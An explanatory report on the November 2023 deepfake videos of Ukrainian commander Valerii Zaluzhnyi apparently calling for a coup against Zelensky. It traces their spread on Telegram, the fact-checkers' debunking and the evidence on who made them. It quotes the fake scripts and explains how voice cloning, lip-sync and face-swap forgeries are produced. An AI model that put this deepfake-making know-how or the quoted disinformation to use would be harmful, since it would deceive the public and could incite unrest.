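# The November 2023 deepfakes of Ukrainian commander Valerii Zaluzhnyi calling for a coup against Zelensky

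## What was happening between Zelensky and Zaluzhnyi, and what is a deepfake?

On 7 November 2023 Radio Truha, a Russian-language channel on the messaging app Telegram, posted a video of General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then commander-in-chief of Ukraine's armed forces. In it he appeared to accuse President Volodymyr Zelensky of murder and to tell soldiers to march on Kyiv. The video was a deepfake, and more followed within a week. A deepfake is video or audio made or altered with machine learning so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not.

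Zelensky and Zaluzhnyi were already quarrelling when the deepfakes appeared, and the quarrel had become public only days before.

### The president and the general

Zelensky, a former television comedian, won the presidency in 2019. Ukraine's president is commander-in-chief and appoints the officer who runs the armed forces day to day. On 27 July 2021 Zelensky gave that job to Zaluzhnyi, who was 48 and had never served in the Soviet army. Seven months later Russia launched its full-scale invasion, and Zaluzhnyi got much of the credit when the Russians failed to take Kyiv. In a January 2023 poll, 87% of Ukrainians liked him and 4% disliked him. In December 2023, after a bad year at the front, 88% still said they trusted him.

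Martial law forbids elections in Ukraine, so there was no vote to show how Zaluzhnyi's popularity compared with Zelensky's. Zaluzhnyi had announced no political ambitions, but keeping him meant leaving a possible opponent in charge of the army. If Zelensky sacked him, he risked angering soldiers and voters and would free Zaluzhnyi to run against him. Zaluzhnyi's popularity also made him useful to a forger, because few people would have taken a call for a coup seriously from a general whom the troops did not know or respect.

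### From the counteroffensive to the first video

The most important dispute between them in 2023 was over that summer's counteroffensive. Zaluzhnyi gave his version in a February 2026 interview with the Associated Press, which The Independent used as the basis for *Zelensky’s ‘rival’ reveals deep rift between them after army ousting and raid*. He said he had drawn up a plan with help from NATO partners to gather enough troops into a "single fist" to retake the occupied part of the Zaporizhzhia region, then push south to the Sea of Azov. That would have cut the land corridor through which Russia supplied Crimea. According to Zaluzhnyi, Zelensky and other officials would not commit the resources, and the army ended up spread over a wide area.

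Two Western defense officials, speaking anonymously, backed his account of how the operation departed from the plan. Their support is decent evidence of what happened, but weaker evidence of who was at fault. Military experts had also criticized the offensive as too ambitious and too late, because the delay gave Russian forces time to fortify. Zelensky's office declined to comment on the interview.

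In the autumn of 2023 the public knew little of this. What it saw was a run of events over nine days.

On 30 October, *Time* magazine published a report that relied on anonymous sources in the president's office for its account of Zelensky's state of mind. According to a summary by Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog, the sources said he believed blindly in victory even though the counteroffensive had failed hopelessly.

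On 1 November *The Economist* ran an interview with Zaluzhnyi and an essay by him. He compared the front to the First World War and said that the technology on both sides had produced a stalemate: "There will most likely be no deep and beautiful breakthrough." He also admitted he had been wrong to expect that casualties on the scale of Russia's, which he put at 150,000 dead or more, would stop the war. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2024) dated the open rift to this interview.

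On 3 November Zelensky replaced Major General Viktor Khorenko, the commander of Ukraine's Special Operations Forces. Khorenko said he had learned of his dismissal from the media, and this encouraged speculation about the reason for it.

On 4 November Zelensky responded to the *Economist* article by saying that the situation was "not a stalemate". The two men had now publicly contradicted each other about the state of the war, but neither had questioned the other's loyalty, and Zaluzhnyi had not hinted at disobeying orders.

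Then, on 6 November, Zaluzhnyi's aide and friend Major Hennadiy Chastiakov died at home on his birthday. Zaluzhnyi first announced that an unknown explosive device had gone off in one of the presents, which sounded like an assassination. Interior Minister Ihor Klymenko soon gave the investigators' account. A fellow officer had given Chastiakov grenades as a gift, and Chastiakov was showing them to his 13-year-old son when the boy took one and began to turn its ring. Chastiakov took the grenade back and pulled the ring, setting it off. The blast killed him and seriously injured his son. Police identified the officer and found two similar grenades in a search.

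On this account, the death was an accident with live ammunition. The first version persisted, even among fact-checkers. Myth Detector, a Georgian fact-checking project, wrote in its article on the fakes that someone had "planted" the device in a present, which implies a deliberate killing.

On the evening of 7 November, Volodymyr Ariev, a member of parliament for the opposition party European Solidarity, wrote on Facebook that Defense Minister Rustem Umerov had asked the president to dismiss Zaluzhnyi. Detector Media reported that Ariev deleted the post 20 minutes later and called it a mistake. By then, pro-Russian Telegram channels had picked it up. Umerov responded that such manipulation served Russian propaganda. The first fake video appeared the same evening.

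Around these events a good deal of rumor was circulating, most of it without any named source. Detector Media collected examples from pro-Russian channels and bloggers:

- Andriy Yermak, the head of the president's office, had supposedly demanded that Zaluzhnyi renounce politics in public and join Zelensky's team.
- Khorenko's removal was supposedly Yermak's way of showing that he meant it.
- The president's office had supposedly ordered officials to hush up Chastiakov's death, which some channels presented as a veiled threat to the general.
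- Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of the National Security and Defense Council, was supposedly about to take over the army. The blogger Anatoliy Shariy spread this one.

The last claim turned out to be wrong, because Danilov never got the job. The others were harder to rebut because they attached an unproven motive to a real event. Khorenko had lost his post and Chastiakov was dead, so anyone denying the claims had to concede those facts.

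### The dismissal and what Zaluzhnyi has said since

The two men also disagreed about mobilization that winter. At the end of 2023 Zelensky said he had turned down a request from the military to mobilize up to 500,000 more people, and that he first wanted to know how it would work and who would pay. Zaluzhnyi replied on 26 December that the command had made no formal request, although the General Staff did think the army needed about that many. On 8 February 2024 Zelensky dismissed Zaluzhnyi and replaced him with Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander of the ground forces.

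The dismissal shows that Zelensky was willing to remove his most popular general, but it does not confirm Ariev's claim that Umerov had asked him to do so three months earlier, before the row over mobilization.

The parting was outwardly civil. Zelensky awarded Zaluzhnyi the title Hero of Ukraine and in March 2024 named him ambassador to the United Kingdom. Zaluzhnyi formally took up the post that July. Political analysts widely saw the appointment as a way to keep a rival at a distance. He was still ambassador on 1 December 2026, when a Ukrainian news site published the profile *Залужний* (Багровий, 2026).

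Zaluzhnyi said little about the rift for two years, until the Associated Press interview. In it, he discussed the counteroffensive and also said that dozens of agents from the SBU, Ukraine's domestic security service, came to search his office one evening in mid-September 2022, after a tense meeting at Zelensky's headquarters. He said that he stopped them from going through documents and computers, and that he phoned the president's chief of staff and warned him: "I will fight with you and have already called in reinforcements".

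The SBU denies that it searched the office. It says the address came up in an organized crime investigation that had nothing to do with the general. According to a court document obtained by the Associated Press, the SBU asked a Kyiv court two days before the alleged raid for a warrant to search a strip club at that address. But two of the club's employees said it had closed at that location before the invasion. Zaluzhnyi does not believe the agency could have mistaken the country's main command center for a nightclub. The Associated Press could not confirm that the raid took place.

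If Zaluzhnyi's account is accurate, he threatened in 2022 to use troops against state security agents in the middle of the capital. That is closer to the scenario in the fake videos than anything the public knew about in November 2023, but it is far short of a coup, since he says he was protecting a command post. He said that he and Zelensky had met twice since his dismissal and that both conversations were "absolutely friendly".

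The political rivalry has become more open since then. Cyprus Mail (2026) reported in February 2026 that Zaluzhnyi had never voiced an ambition to run for office, and he told the Associated Press that he would not discuss the subject until the war or martial law ended. By July, Euronews' *Ukraine’s former commander-in-chief to run for president, reports say* (2026) described him as reportedly willing to stand once the situation allowed. The story came from the newspaper Ukrainska Pravda, which cited unnamed people around both men. According to ВолиньPost's retelling, *Залужний підтвердив, що балотуватиметься в президенти, хоч його намагалися відмовити*, Zelensky asked him directly whether he would run if elections took place that autumn, and Zaluzhnyi said yes.

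Polls show that Zaluzhnyi would be a serious presidential candidate, but they differ on who would lead. An Ipsos survey from January 2026 had him ahead of Zelensky by 23% to 20%. A survey by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, reported in Novinky's *Favority ukrajinských prezidentských voleb by byli Zelenskyj a Zalužnyj*, had Zelensky ahead in a first round by 31% to 18.6%.

### Why Telegram matters

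The first fake and most of the rumors appeared on Telegram, a messaging app that also lets anyone open a channel and broadcast anonymously to an unlimited number of subscribers. Readers can forward a post to other channels and chats with a couple of taps. Subscribers may not be able to tell whether an editor, a lone prankster, or an intelligence service runs a channel.

After the invasion, Telegram channels became a main source of news for many Ukrainians. NGL.media's investigation *Trukha* (2023), published two months before the fakes, cited research by the Ukrainian Institute of Media and Communication that found the number of people who turned to Telegram channels first for news had doubled since February 2022. The most popular channel, Trukha Ukraina, had about 2.8 million followers. Despite the similar name, it has no connection with Radio Truha. It grew by quickly posting photos and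 videos of missile strikes, often from readers it paid, and it usually gave no source for what it published.

NGL.media reporters also posed as customers and asked Trukha to publish invented allegations about the mayor of a large city. The channel's sales agent softened some of the adjectives, kept the allegations and quoted a price of $4,000. Ukrainian law did not count Telegram channels as media, so they did not have to register or disclose their owners. Trukha's real owner was disputed, and the reporters spent two months building a case about who he was.

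Officials also use Telegram, so real statements by commanders appeared there alongside paid posts and forgeries. This made it harder for Ukrainians to tell whether a video of Zaluzhnyi was real. He had to disown a Telegram account, @Zaluzhniy_ua, that someone had opened in his name.

### How a recorded address becomes a deepfake

A forger making a deepfake of a general's speech usually starts with a genuine recording of an earlier speech, called the source footage. The best footage shows the speaker facing the camera in even light, with little movement and nothing in front of the mouth. Wartime leaders often record addresses like this.

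The next step is to clone the voice. A speech model learns from recordings of thousands of people how text corresponds to sound, and it learns to represent the speaker's identity separately. The forger gives the software a sample of the target talking, and the software converts it into a list of numbers that captures the voice's timbre and manner. It then combines those numbers with a new script to generate a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. Another program, a vocoder, turns the chart into audible speech. The sample can be short. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, a model that imitated a voice from three seconds of audio. Alternatively, an actor can read the script, and the software swaps in the target's timbre while keeping the actor's pauses and emphasis, which helps when the speech is supposed to sound angry.

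The picture now has to match the sound. One simple program that does this is Wav2Lip, which researchers in Hyderabad and Bath published in 2020. It finds the face in each frame and blanks out the lower half. It then takes a fifth of a second of the new audio and draws a mouth that could be making that sound, using other frames of the same person as a guide to the lips, teeth and skin. The program then pastes the new mouth into the original frame. During training, a second network detects when lips and speech are out of sync, and the network that draws the mouth is adjusted until few mismatches are detected. Wav2Lip draws faces at only 96 by 96 pixels, so the mouth tends to look softer than the rest of the picture. Other systems redraw the cheeks and jaw as well, or the entire face, and give a cleaner result. Heavy compression and a phone screen hide many of the remaining flaws.

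Everything outside the redrawn area is still genuine, including the uniform, the room, the hands and often the eyes, which makes the result persuasive. It also makes the fake easier to expose, because the blinks and gestures come from a different speech, and anyone who finds the source footage can compare the two recordings.

In a face swap, an actor performs the whole scene, and software replaces the actor's face with the target's. In the classic design, one network learns to compress pictures of both people into a shared description of expression and pose, and two others each learn to rebuild one person's face from that description. The forger feeds in the actor's frames and rebuilds the face with the target's network, so the target's face takes on the actor's expressions. The video keeps the actor's body, movements and setting, so the forger needs someone of the right build, a convincing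 uniform and a plausible room. The forger has to fake the voice separately.

An overdub is much cruder. The forger lays a new voice track over real footage and leaves the lips as they were. The picture requires only ordinary editing software, not AI, and an impersonator can supply the voice. If the voice comes from a cloning program, the sound is a deepfake even though the image is untouched. Overdubs work best when the speaker is far from the camera, turned away or partly hidden, because in a close-up viewers can see that the lips don't match the words.

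All of these methods can be quick. In the first fake, Zaluzhnyi appeared to blame Zelensky for the death of Chastiakov, Zaluzhnyi's aide, on 6 November. The video was online on the 7th, so its maker wrote that part of the script, produced the voice and fitted the lips to it in little more than a day.

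## What did the videos say, how did they spread and how were they exposed?

Radio Truha posted the coup video at 8:33 p.m. on 7 November 2023, according to Kyiv Post, citing the Ukrainian news outlet Babel. Bronovytska's *Deepfakes as Digital Propaganda* records that the caption announced that Zaluzhnyi had started a military coup. In the video, the fake Zaluzhnyi says in Ukrainian that Zelensky has killed his aide, will kill him next and is going to hand the country to Putin. He blames the president for the failed counteroffensive, in which he says half a million soldiers were lost, and warns that the media will keep quiet out of loyalty to Zelensky. Then he tells civilians to gather in the squares and soldiers to disobey "criminal orders". "Immediately deploy your weapons and enter Kyiv," he tells the soldiers, in the translation by StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site.

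### Six fakes in about a week

The coup video may have been the second fake, although most accounts treat it as the first. *Russian War Report* (2023), a bulletin from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that Radio Truha posted a different video on the evening of 6 November, within hours of the death of Zaluzhnyi's aide, Hennadiy Chastiakov. In it, the fake general says his birthday has already passed and asks people not to give him presents. The forger framed the video with graphics copied from the Armed Forces.

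Myth Detector dates the birthday video to 7–8 November. DFRLab's date of 6 November is more exact, and its researchers archived the post. The video's joke also depends on the first account of Chastiakov's death, that a bomb was hidden in a present, and that account was newest on the 6th. If DFRLab is right, someone posted the deepfake of Zaluzhnyi the same day his aide died.

At 2:16 a.m., less than six hours after the coup video, a related channel, Trukha Barcelona, posted another video. In it, the fake Zaluzhnyi complained that the media had, as expected, dismissed his appeal as a deepfake and Russian propaganda because Zelensky owned all of them. Either Ukrainian outlets had already called out the coup video that night, or the forger wrote the script assuming they would. Myth Detector credits this video to Radio Truha, but Kyiv Post and DFRLab name Trukha Barcelona, and DFRLab archived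 the post there. Both channels may have posted it.

On 10 November Radio Truha switched to a fake Zelensky, who said that Zaluzhnyi could not deny the earlier videos because he had accidentally killed himself with a hand grenade, and that narcotics had been found in his house. The fake president also said that the war might last decades, that there would be no more elections, and that everyone would go to the front regardless of age or sex, because Ukrainian land mattered more than millions of Ukrainians. Zaluzhnyi could disprove the claim that he was dead by appearing in public.

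Two more fake videos followed. In one, which circulated on 12–13 November, Zaluzhnyi appeared to tell soldiers to leave the trenches and overthrow Zelensky. On 13 November Trukha Barcelona posted the other, in which a fake Zelensky ordered troops out of Avdiivka, a town in the Donbas then under Russian assault. It included footage of a military cemetery. In *Fake video*, a fact-check for the state news agency Ukrinform, Olenin traced the footage of Zelensky to his genuine address of 31 October, in which he thanked the defenders of Avdiivka and did not mention a withdrawal.

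That makes four fakes of Zaluzhnyi and two of Zelensky, but few sources give those numbers. Kyiv Post counted two videos, the coup appeal and the complaint about the media. DFRLab counted three of Zaluzhnyi, adding the birthday video, and also covered the Avdiivka fake of Zelensky. Myth Detector covered all four of Zaluzhnyi and the fake of Zelensky announcing the general's death, but not the Avdiivka one. The counts seem to differ because the outlets stopped looking at different points, since nobody disputes that the six fakes existed.

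Ukrainians also made their own deepfake, in which a fake Zaluzhnyi admits to quarrelling with Zelensky over which target in the occupied territories to hit. Andrii Yusov, a spokesman for Ukraine's military intelligence, said "I prefer this version" when he mentioned the video on 9 November, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Deepfakes with Ukraine's army chief* (2023).

### From Telegram to Facebook and TikTok

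The birthday video ended with @RadioTruha, the handle of a channel that described itself as partly humorous. Some pro-Kremlin Telegram channels cut off this ending before reposting the video. The coup video never ended with the handle. Anyone who saw a repost of either video could therefore have seen Zaluzhnyi appear to make a statement, with no handle pointing to the channel.

The Center for Countering Disinformation (CCD), a body under Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council that publicly labels hostile disinformation, reported that the coup video had spread on TikTok, X and Telegram. It also reached Facebook. Myth Detector's *A DEEPFAKE Video Was Used to Announce Zaluzhnyi’s Ouster* lists three Georgian and five Russian-language posts from 7–8 November, along with two Russian websites. Some of the posts added that the defense minister had begun proceedings to remove Zaluzhnyi,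 a claim that opposition deputy Volodymyr Ariev had mistakenly made and then withdrawn on the evening of 7 November.

Posts in Serbian and Bulgarian also spread the videos. *Deepfake Video Manipulates that General Zaluzhny Is Preparing a Military Coup*, by the North Macedonian fact-checking service Truthmeter, describes a Facebook post that shared the Ukrainian speech with a Serbian translation. The post's caption invited readers to see and hear "who is the Nazi Zelenskyy". The trenches clip appeared on TikTok on 13 November with a Bulgarian caption.

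These are the countries where fact-checkers were looking, so they may not be where the videos spread most. Myth Detector, for example, wrote both of its articles under Facebook's fact-checking program, which covers Facebook. A clip that circulated in private chats, or in a language with no such project, would not appear in this record.

Bronovytska gives the best figure for reach. Radio Truha's original post of the coup video had 385,200 views and 11,800 shares by 23 November 2024. For two of the other videos, DFRLab recorded figures on 16 November 2023. The birthday video had 233,000 views and 1,500 shares, and the complaint about the media had almost 300,000 views and 7,500 shares. Viewers shared the coup video about three times per hundred views and the birthday video less than once. The comparison is rough because the readings are a year apart, but people seem to have been most eager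 to share the call to march on Kyiv.

These numbers don't show how many people were deceived. One person can account for several views, and the viewers included journalists, researchers, Russians enjoying the spectacle and Ukrainians laughing at it. Bronovytska read the counter a year after the event, so the total doesn't show how many people watched in the first few hours, when a false order to the army could have done the most harm. The total also misses some views, because Telegram's counter includes forwarded copies but starts from zero when a channel downloads a video, trims it and uploads it again. There are no comparable totals for TikTok, X or Facebook.

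### The checks, and how much each one proves

The quickest check was to look at Zaluzhnyi's own channels. He had announced Chastiakov's death on Telegram on 6 November, so he was evidently using the account. Myth Detector found no call for a coup in official sources or the Ukrainian press. That would be close to conclusive for an ordinary announcement, but a general in the middle of a coup might lose control of his accounts. The forgers had written that excuse into their scripts, which said that the media were silent and that Zelensky owned every outlet. The excuse soon became implausible, because no units marched on Kyiv and Zaluzhnyi commanded the army for another three months.

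On 8 November the CCD published a notice, which Detector Media reproduced. The CCD said that hostile channels were systematically spreading a deepfake of the commander-in-chief, who had made no such statement and had not called for a coup. The CCD responded quickly and could ask the general's staff, but its notice didn't demonstrate that the video was fake. The CCD also operates under a council chaired by Zelensky, whom the video accused of murder, so viewers already inclined to believe the video had little reason to accept the denial. The CCD's other finding, that the video first appeared on Radio Truha, was more useful to skeptics because they could check the channel themselves.

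StopFake says the CCD had warned on 7 November that operations of this kind were coming. A Ukrainian colonel, Anatoly Stefan, also said he had expected a lot of disinformation about Zaluzhnyi. These forecasts have almost no bearing on whether the video was genuine, because disinformation was easy to predict after a week in which the president and the general had contradicted each other in public. StopFake also does not give the hour of the CCD's warning, so it may have come after the coup video.

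The Armed Forces also made a statement, reported in RBC-Ukraine's *Russians spreading deepfakes with Ukraine's top officials*. It carries a different weight from the CCD's because it came from the institution that Zaluzhnyi was supposedly turning against the government. It sensibly advised people to check whether an official source had published the video, and not to share it if none had. But it also declared that the "entire military and political leadership of Ukraine is united". That was hard to reconcile with the argument over whether the front had reached a stalemate, though doubting the claim was no reason to believe the video.

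StopFake produced the most valuable evidence that the coup video was fake. Its journalists ran stills from the video through Google's reverse image search and found an address about the escalation along the front line, which Zaluzhnyi had recorded on 18 February 2022, six days before the full-scale invasion. This is better evidence than any denial because it shows where the picture came from, and anyone can compare the two recordings without having to trust StopFake.

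StopFake said this was "most likely" the source footage. Truthmeter repeated the finding without that qualification. Its article otherwise follows StopFake's checks point by point, so it is not a separate investigation.

StopFake also ran the video through Deepware, an online scanner that looks for signs of facial manipulation by AI. It reported that Deepware rated the video suspicious, but did not give a score. Such scanners are trained on examples of real and altered faces and estimate which group a new video resembles. They can miss fakes or flag real videos, especially when the footage has lost detail by passing through several messaging apps. The rating adds support to the evidence from the source footage, but on its own it would justify little more than a closer look, and it does not cover the voice.

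People who examine forgeries for a living or for research disagreed about how realistic the videos looked, even though they already knew they were fake. StopFake noticed flashing light, unnatural movement of the eyelids and mouth, and moments when the face did not fit the words. DFRLab also thought the voice had changed. Myth Detector, however, found the videos realistic and called the shadows, lip movements, intonation and facial expressions very natural. Bronovytska wrote that the general looked very unnatural, but also that the video was much harder to recognize as fake than the 2022 deepfake of Zelensky surrendering. This disagreement is a good reason not to judge such videos by eye, especially since a soldier watching on a phone would have had a worse picture and no warning.

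Nobody has established which software the forger used. StopFake's article mentions a GAN, or generative adversarial network, in its general explanation of how deepfakes work, which Truthmeter repeated. In a GAN, one neural network produces images while a second tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. StopFake did not find traces of a particular program, and there were other ways to make such a video in 2023.

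If the footage began as a real recording of Zaluzhnyi, the forger didn't need a face swap and probably used lip-sync software. The odd eyelids suggest that the software altered more than the mouth. There is little more published evidence about how the footage was made.

### The trenches clip

The clip of 12–13 November shows how loosely people used the word "deepfake". In its *Fact Check*, the American fact-checking company Lead Stories examined and transcribed the TikTok copy with the Bulgarian caption. The general begins, "It is me again!" He calls on soldiers to leave the trenches and go to Kyiv, and declares a "peaceful march of justice", which is close to the name Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary group, gave his mutiny against Russia's military leadership that June. The general says he has 2,000 fighters, several tanks and some armored personnel carriers, and that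 he is speaking through Zлой Пруф, a popular Russian Telegram channel, because Ukrainian channels refuse to broadcast him.

All of this is in Russian. Ukraine's commander-in-chief would be calling his own troops to revolt in the enemy's language, through the enemy's media.

Lead Stories observed that the voice was not Zaluzhnyi's, that it was out of sync with the lips, and that the footage came from a greeting he had recorded for Armed Forces Day, 6 December 2022. A reverse image search found the original on the Ukrainian news site Censor, which linked to the same video on the general's official Telegram channel, with the text of the speech. Ukrinform's *I believe in our victory* reported the greeting when he posted it. In it, he told the troops he was proud to be their commander. Since the original video and its text are available, there is no serious doubt that the clip was fake.

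Myth Detector called the clip a deepfake and thought it resembled one of Radio Truha's videos. The evidence fits an overdub better, because lip-sync software should have matched the mouth to the new words, and here the two did not match. A badly made deepfake could also drift out of sync, and neither outlet published the frame-by-frame comparison with the original that would settle the question. The two videos may look alike only because both were made from Zaluzhnyi's official addresses.

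The voice could have come from an impersonator or from software. Other clips from that winter combined old footage with synthetic audio. Detector Media's *Valerii Zaluzhnyi allegedly created a petition for the “mobilization” of people’s deputies* describes one in which the general supposedly threatened to resign if a petition to draft members of parliament had too few signatures by 5 January 2024. VoxCheck, a Ukrainian fact-checking project, concluded that the forger had generated the audio with AI and laid it over existing footage.

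### The coup fake of February 2024

The coup story came back at the end of January 2024, when rumors of Zaluzhnyi's dismissal spread. On 29 January, a TikTok account posted a clip in which the general appeared to comment on the rumors. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2024) found that someone had altered the audio. Russian Telegram channels then circulated an address in which he appeared to respond to news of his removal by urging the army to march on Kyiv and seize power.

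Ukraine's Center for Strategic Communications and Information Security, a government body separate from the CCD, exposed this video. According to its findings, reported in RBC-Ukraine's *Russian propagandists spread fresh fake news about Zaluzhnyi*, the forger took Zaluzhnyi's Armed Forces Day address of 6 December 2023, changed the colors and blurred the background, presumably to make the original harder to recognize. The fake speech described "complete failure on the front", "total corruption in Ukraine" and soldiers going to slaughter. NikVesti's *Alleged call for a coup* adds that no such video was on the general's official or personal pages. VoxCheck also dated the original to 6 December, using a reverse image search, according to Detector Media's *Valerii Zaluzhnyi allegedly announced a “coup d’etat” after his “resignation”*.

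Ukrinform's *Zaluzhnyi's dismissal caused wave of absurd Russian fakes*, published after he lost the job on 8 February, gives a different year for the source footage of a coup deepfake. It identifies the footage as the Armed Forces Day greeting of 6 December 2022.

This could be a slip, since Zaluzhnyi recorded a greeting for the same holiday in both years. Ukrainska Pravda's *Military command congratulates Ukrainian soldiers on Ukrainian Armed Forces Day* (2023) confirms the date of the later message, and Ukranews' *I bow my head to your feat. Zaluzhnyi congratulates brothers- and sisters-in-arms* reports that it included a video. But the words suggest that there were two separate clips. In the clip Ukrinform describes, the general orders soldiers out of the trenches and toward Kyiv, and claims that 2,000 fighters follow him. That is the script of the November clip, which was on TikTok on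 13 November 2023 and so cannot contain footage recorded three weeks later.

Most likely, someone recirculated the old overdub after the dismissal, when a newer fake built on the 2023 greeting was already spreading. Ukrinform listed the old clip among fakes created in response to the dismissal, apparently without noticing that it was three months old. Or Ukrinform may have confused the two, for instance by hearing of the new fake and finding a debunking of the earlier one. None of the fact-checkers published a comparison of the two files.

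Ukrinform also ran the soundtrack of what may be the same clip through AI or Not, a service that estimates whether a recording is synthetic, and found that the audio was probably AI-generated. If it was the same clip, this adds to the November investigation by suggesting that the trenches clip combined real footage with an artificial voice, though one automated result is weak evidence.

Another version of the story did not use the general's face. DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024) describes a TikTok video in which supposed soldiers of the 117th Territorial Defense Brigade appeal to Zaluzhnyi to oust the government. The brigade replied that the people in the video had never served in it. The CCD suggested that the makers had used deepfake technology, but they may not have needed to. Viewers did not know what these soldiers looked like, so a few men in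 uniform would have been enough.

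## Who made the videos, and did the Kremlin order them?

Nobody seriously disputes that Radio Truha posted the coup video first. Who made it, and whether anyone in the Russian government ordered it, are much harder to establish. A channel can post somebody else's work, and people can make fakes that help Moscow without being told to. Ukrainian officials and several news outlets treated both questions as settled once the video appeared on a pro-Russian channel.

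*Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more careful method, developed for NATO's strategic communications center in Riga and its Ukrainian counterpart. It distinguishes three kinds of evidence: technical (such as payments and domain records), behavioral (how accounts post) and contextual (content, timing and who benefits). It also grades a state's responsibility, from merely encouraging people the state does not control to coordinating or ordering their work. Almost all the public evidence on the Zaluzhnyi videos is contextual, which Smith and colleagues consider more open to interpretation than technical evidence.

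### Radio Truha

The channel's display name was just ТРУХА ("Trukha") with a lightning bolt, according to Bronovytska. Trukha is also the name of Ukraine's largest network of anonymous Telegram channels. Telegram shows the original channel's name above a forwarded post, so a hurried reader could have mistaken a forward of the coup video for a post by the Ukrainian network. That confusion would suit someone trying to deceive Ukrainians, but parody accounts copy names too, and Radio Truha described itself as partly humorous.

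Bronovytska's citation of the post contains two small clues. First, the coup video was post number 260 on Radio Truha. Telegram numbers a channel's posts in sequence, so the channel had published very little by then, whereas a busy news channel can publish that many in a few days. An intelligence service might have set up a new channel to post the video, but a hobbyist's channel would look the same. Second, the caption said the coup had begun "на Украине" ("in Ukraine"), the usual phrase in Russia, whereas many Russian-speaking Ukrainians write "в Украине". This is only weak evidence of an author in Russia, because some Ukrainians still use the older "на Украине" and a forger can pick either.

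No published investigation appears to have named the people who run Radio Truha or Trukha Barcelona, the related channel that posted the follow-up. Kyiv Post called Radio Truha Russian and described the videos as part of a Russian special operation. DFRLab wrote that "pro-Kremlin sources" had created three of the videos. Neither gave evidence about who made them.

Such an investigation might be possible. NGL.media got access to the finances of the Ukrainian Trukha network, including payments through cryptocurrency wallets, when it was trying to identify the network's owners. But that network sold advertising. If Radio Truha had no customers, it may not have left comparable payment records. Smith and colleagues consider financial records among the strongest evidence for attribution and the hardest for outsiders to get.

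The people behind the two channels probably made the videos themselves or worked closely with whoever did. Trukha Barcelona's video was a sequel to Radio Truha's and came out the same night, so someone was producing the videos as a series and both channels had quick access to them. This doesn't show who, if anyone, was paying for them.

### What Ukrainian officials offered as evidence

The CCD said in its 8 November notice that hostile channels were distributing the fakes in a coordinated way, but that does not establish who made them.

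Analysts can test for coordination by comparing posting times. Smith and colleagues describe such a comparison for a campaign about Ukrainian corruption, using messages from July to December 2023, a period that includes the Zaluzhnyi fakes. In a sample of 50 incidents, several Telegram channels reposted the same material within one to three minutes of each other, and many of the posts went back to a single channel, Politika Strany. The campaign's recurring themes included calls to overthrow the government. Smith and colleagues concluded with high confidence that the Russian state had at least shaped the campaign and may have coordinated it. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for the Zaluzhnyi videos.

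In a statement reported by RBC-Ukraine (2023), the Armed Forces also blamed Russia, on the grounds that "the occupiers" often used fake officials and commanders to call on Ukrainians to fight each other.

On 9 November Andrii Yusov, the military intelligence spokesman, pointed to Russia's motive but offered no technical evidence. If someone calls you out to the square, he said, "who benefits from all this?" He answered that Russia wanted an "everyone against everyone" conflict that would demoralize Ukrainians and lead to surrender, according to RBC-Ukraine. Russia clearly stood to benefit, but so did anyone else who wanted Zelensky gone, and a Russian volunteer would have had the same motive as a Russian officer.

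Zelensky made the broadest claim, telling Bloomberg that Russia had a plan, code-named "Maidan 3", to create chaos in Ukraine. The Maidan is Kyiv's central square, the site of mass protests in 2004 and of the uprising that overthrew the pro-Russian president Viktor Yanukovych in 2014. "Maidan is a coup for them, so the operation is understandable," Zelensky said, according to Kyiv Post. The coup video told civilians to gather in the squares, which would fit such a plan.

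Zelensky's evidence was undisclosed intelligence, some of it from partner countries. It may well have been good, but outsiders cannot check it, and he was a party to the quarrel that the videos exploited. A foreign plot was a convenient explanation for him because it made talk of a split in Ukraine's leadership, some of it accurate, look like enemy propaganda.

### The Kremlin documents

The best evidence of Kremlin involvement in the wider effort to discredit Zelensky came on 16 February 2024, eight days after he dismissed Zaluzhnyi, when the Washington Post reported on more than 100 internal Kremlin documents. A European intelligence service had supplied them, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Kremlin conducts special operation to discredit Zelenskyy* (2024).

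Sergei Kiriyenko, first deputy head of Vladimir Putin's administration, organized the campaign. He began working to weaken Ukraine from within after its successful offensives in the Kharkiv and Kherson regions. In January 2023 he told a team of strategists to establish a presence on Ukrainian social media, according to the Kyiv Independent's 2024 article on the *Washington Post*'s reporting. The team's objectives were to discredit Ukraine's military and political leadership, split its elite, demoralize its troops and disorient its population.

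The strategists chose Telegram as their main channel inside Ukraine, avoided openly pro-Russian messages and planned to exaggerate Ukrainian losses. Their targets included lower ratings for Zelensky's team and the army command, and more dismissals and conflicts among the leadership. They measured progress through social media coverage and their own surveys in Ukraine, though Ukrainska Pravda notes that it is unclear how they conducted the surveys.

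After a 2023 meeting of senior officials and experts, the Kremlin planned to intensify Zaluzhnyi's conflict with Zelensky by spreading the line that Zelensky "intends to fire him", according to Obozrevatel's *Alleged conflict between Zelenskyy and Zaluzhnyi was instigated by Kremlin* (2024). The headline goes too far, because the disagreement was real and the Kremlin was trying to make it worse.

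In *WP*, written for the Ukrainian outlet Babel, Opanasenko reports that the campaign produced thousands of social media posts about tension between Zelensky and Zaluzhnyi. Some suggested that Zaluzhnyi could be the next president. Others presented Zelensky as "hysterical and weak" or clinging to power, and said he was getting rid of dangerous rivals because he feared they would push him aside. The campaign also covered other subjects, and one Facebook post claiming that a dead soldier's family had received no help from the state got more than two million views. Workers earned about $660 a month for writing 100 comments a day.

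So the Kremlin was working on this same theme ten months before the coup video appeared. Parts of the video's script also match the plan quite closely. The fake general claims that Ukraine lost half a million soldiers in the counteroffensive, which is the kind of exaggeration the strategists wanted. He also accuses Zelensky of preparing to hand Ukraine to Putin, which is not an openly pro-Russian message.

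But none of these four accounts of the Post's investigation says that the documents mention the Zaluzhnyi deepfakes. Opanasenko describes a fake video from the campaign, but it is a different one, which circulated on Telegram and claimed that Ukraine's leaders wanted "to fight to the last Ukrainian". Ukrainska Pravda's account mentions deepfakes only in reporting that the Post's European source feared the Kremlin was testing the technology, and the source was talking about fakes promoted since the beginning of 2024. A document ordering the coup video would have been a remarkable find in a story about this very conflict, so the Post probably did not have one.

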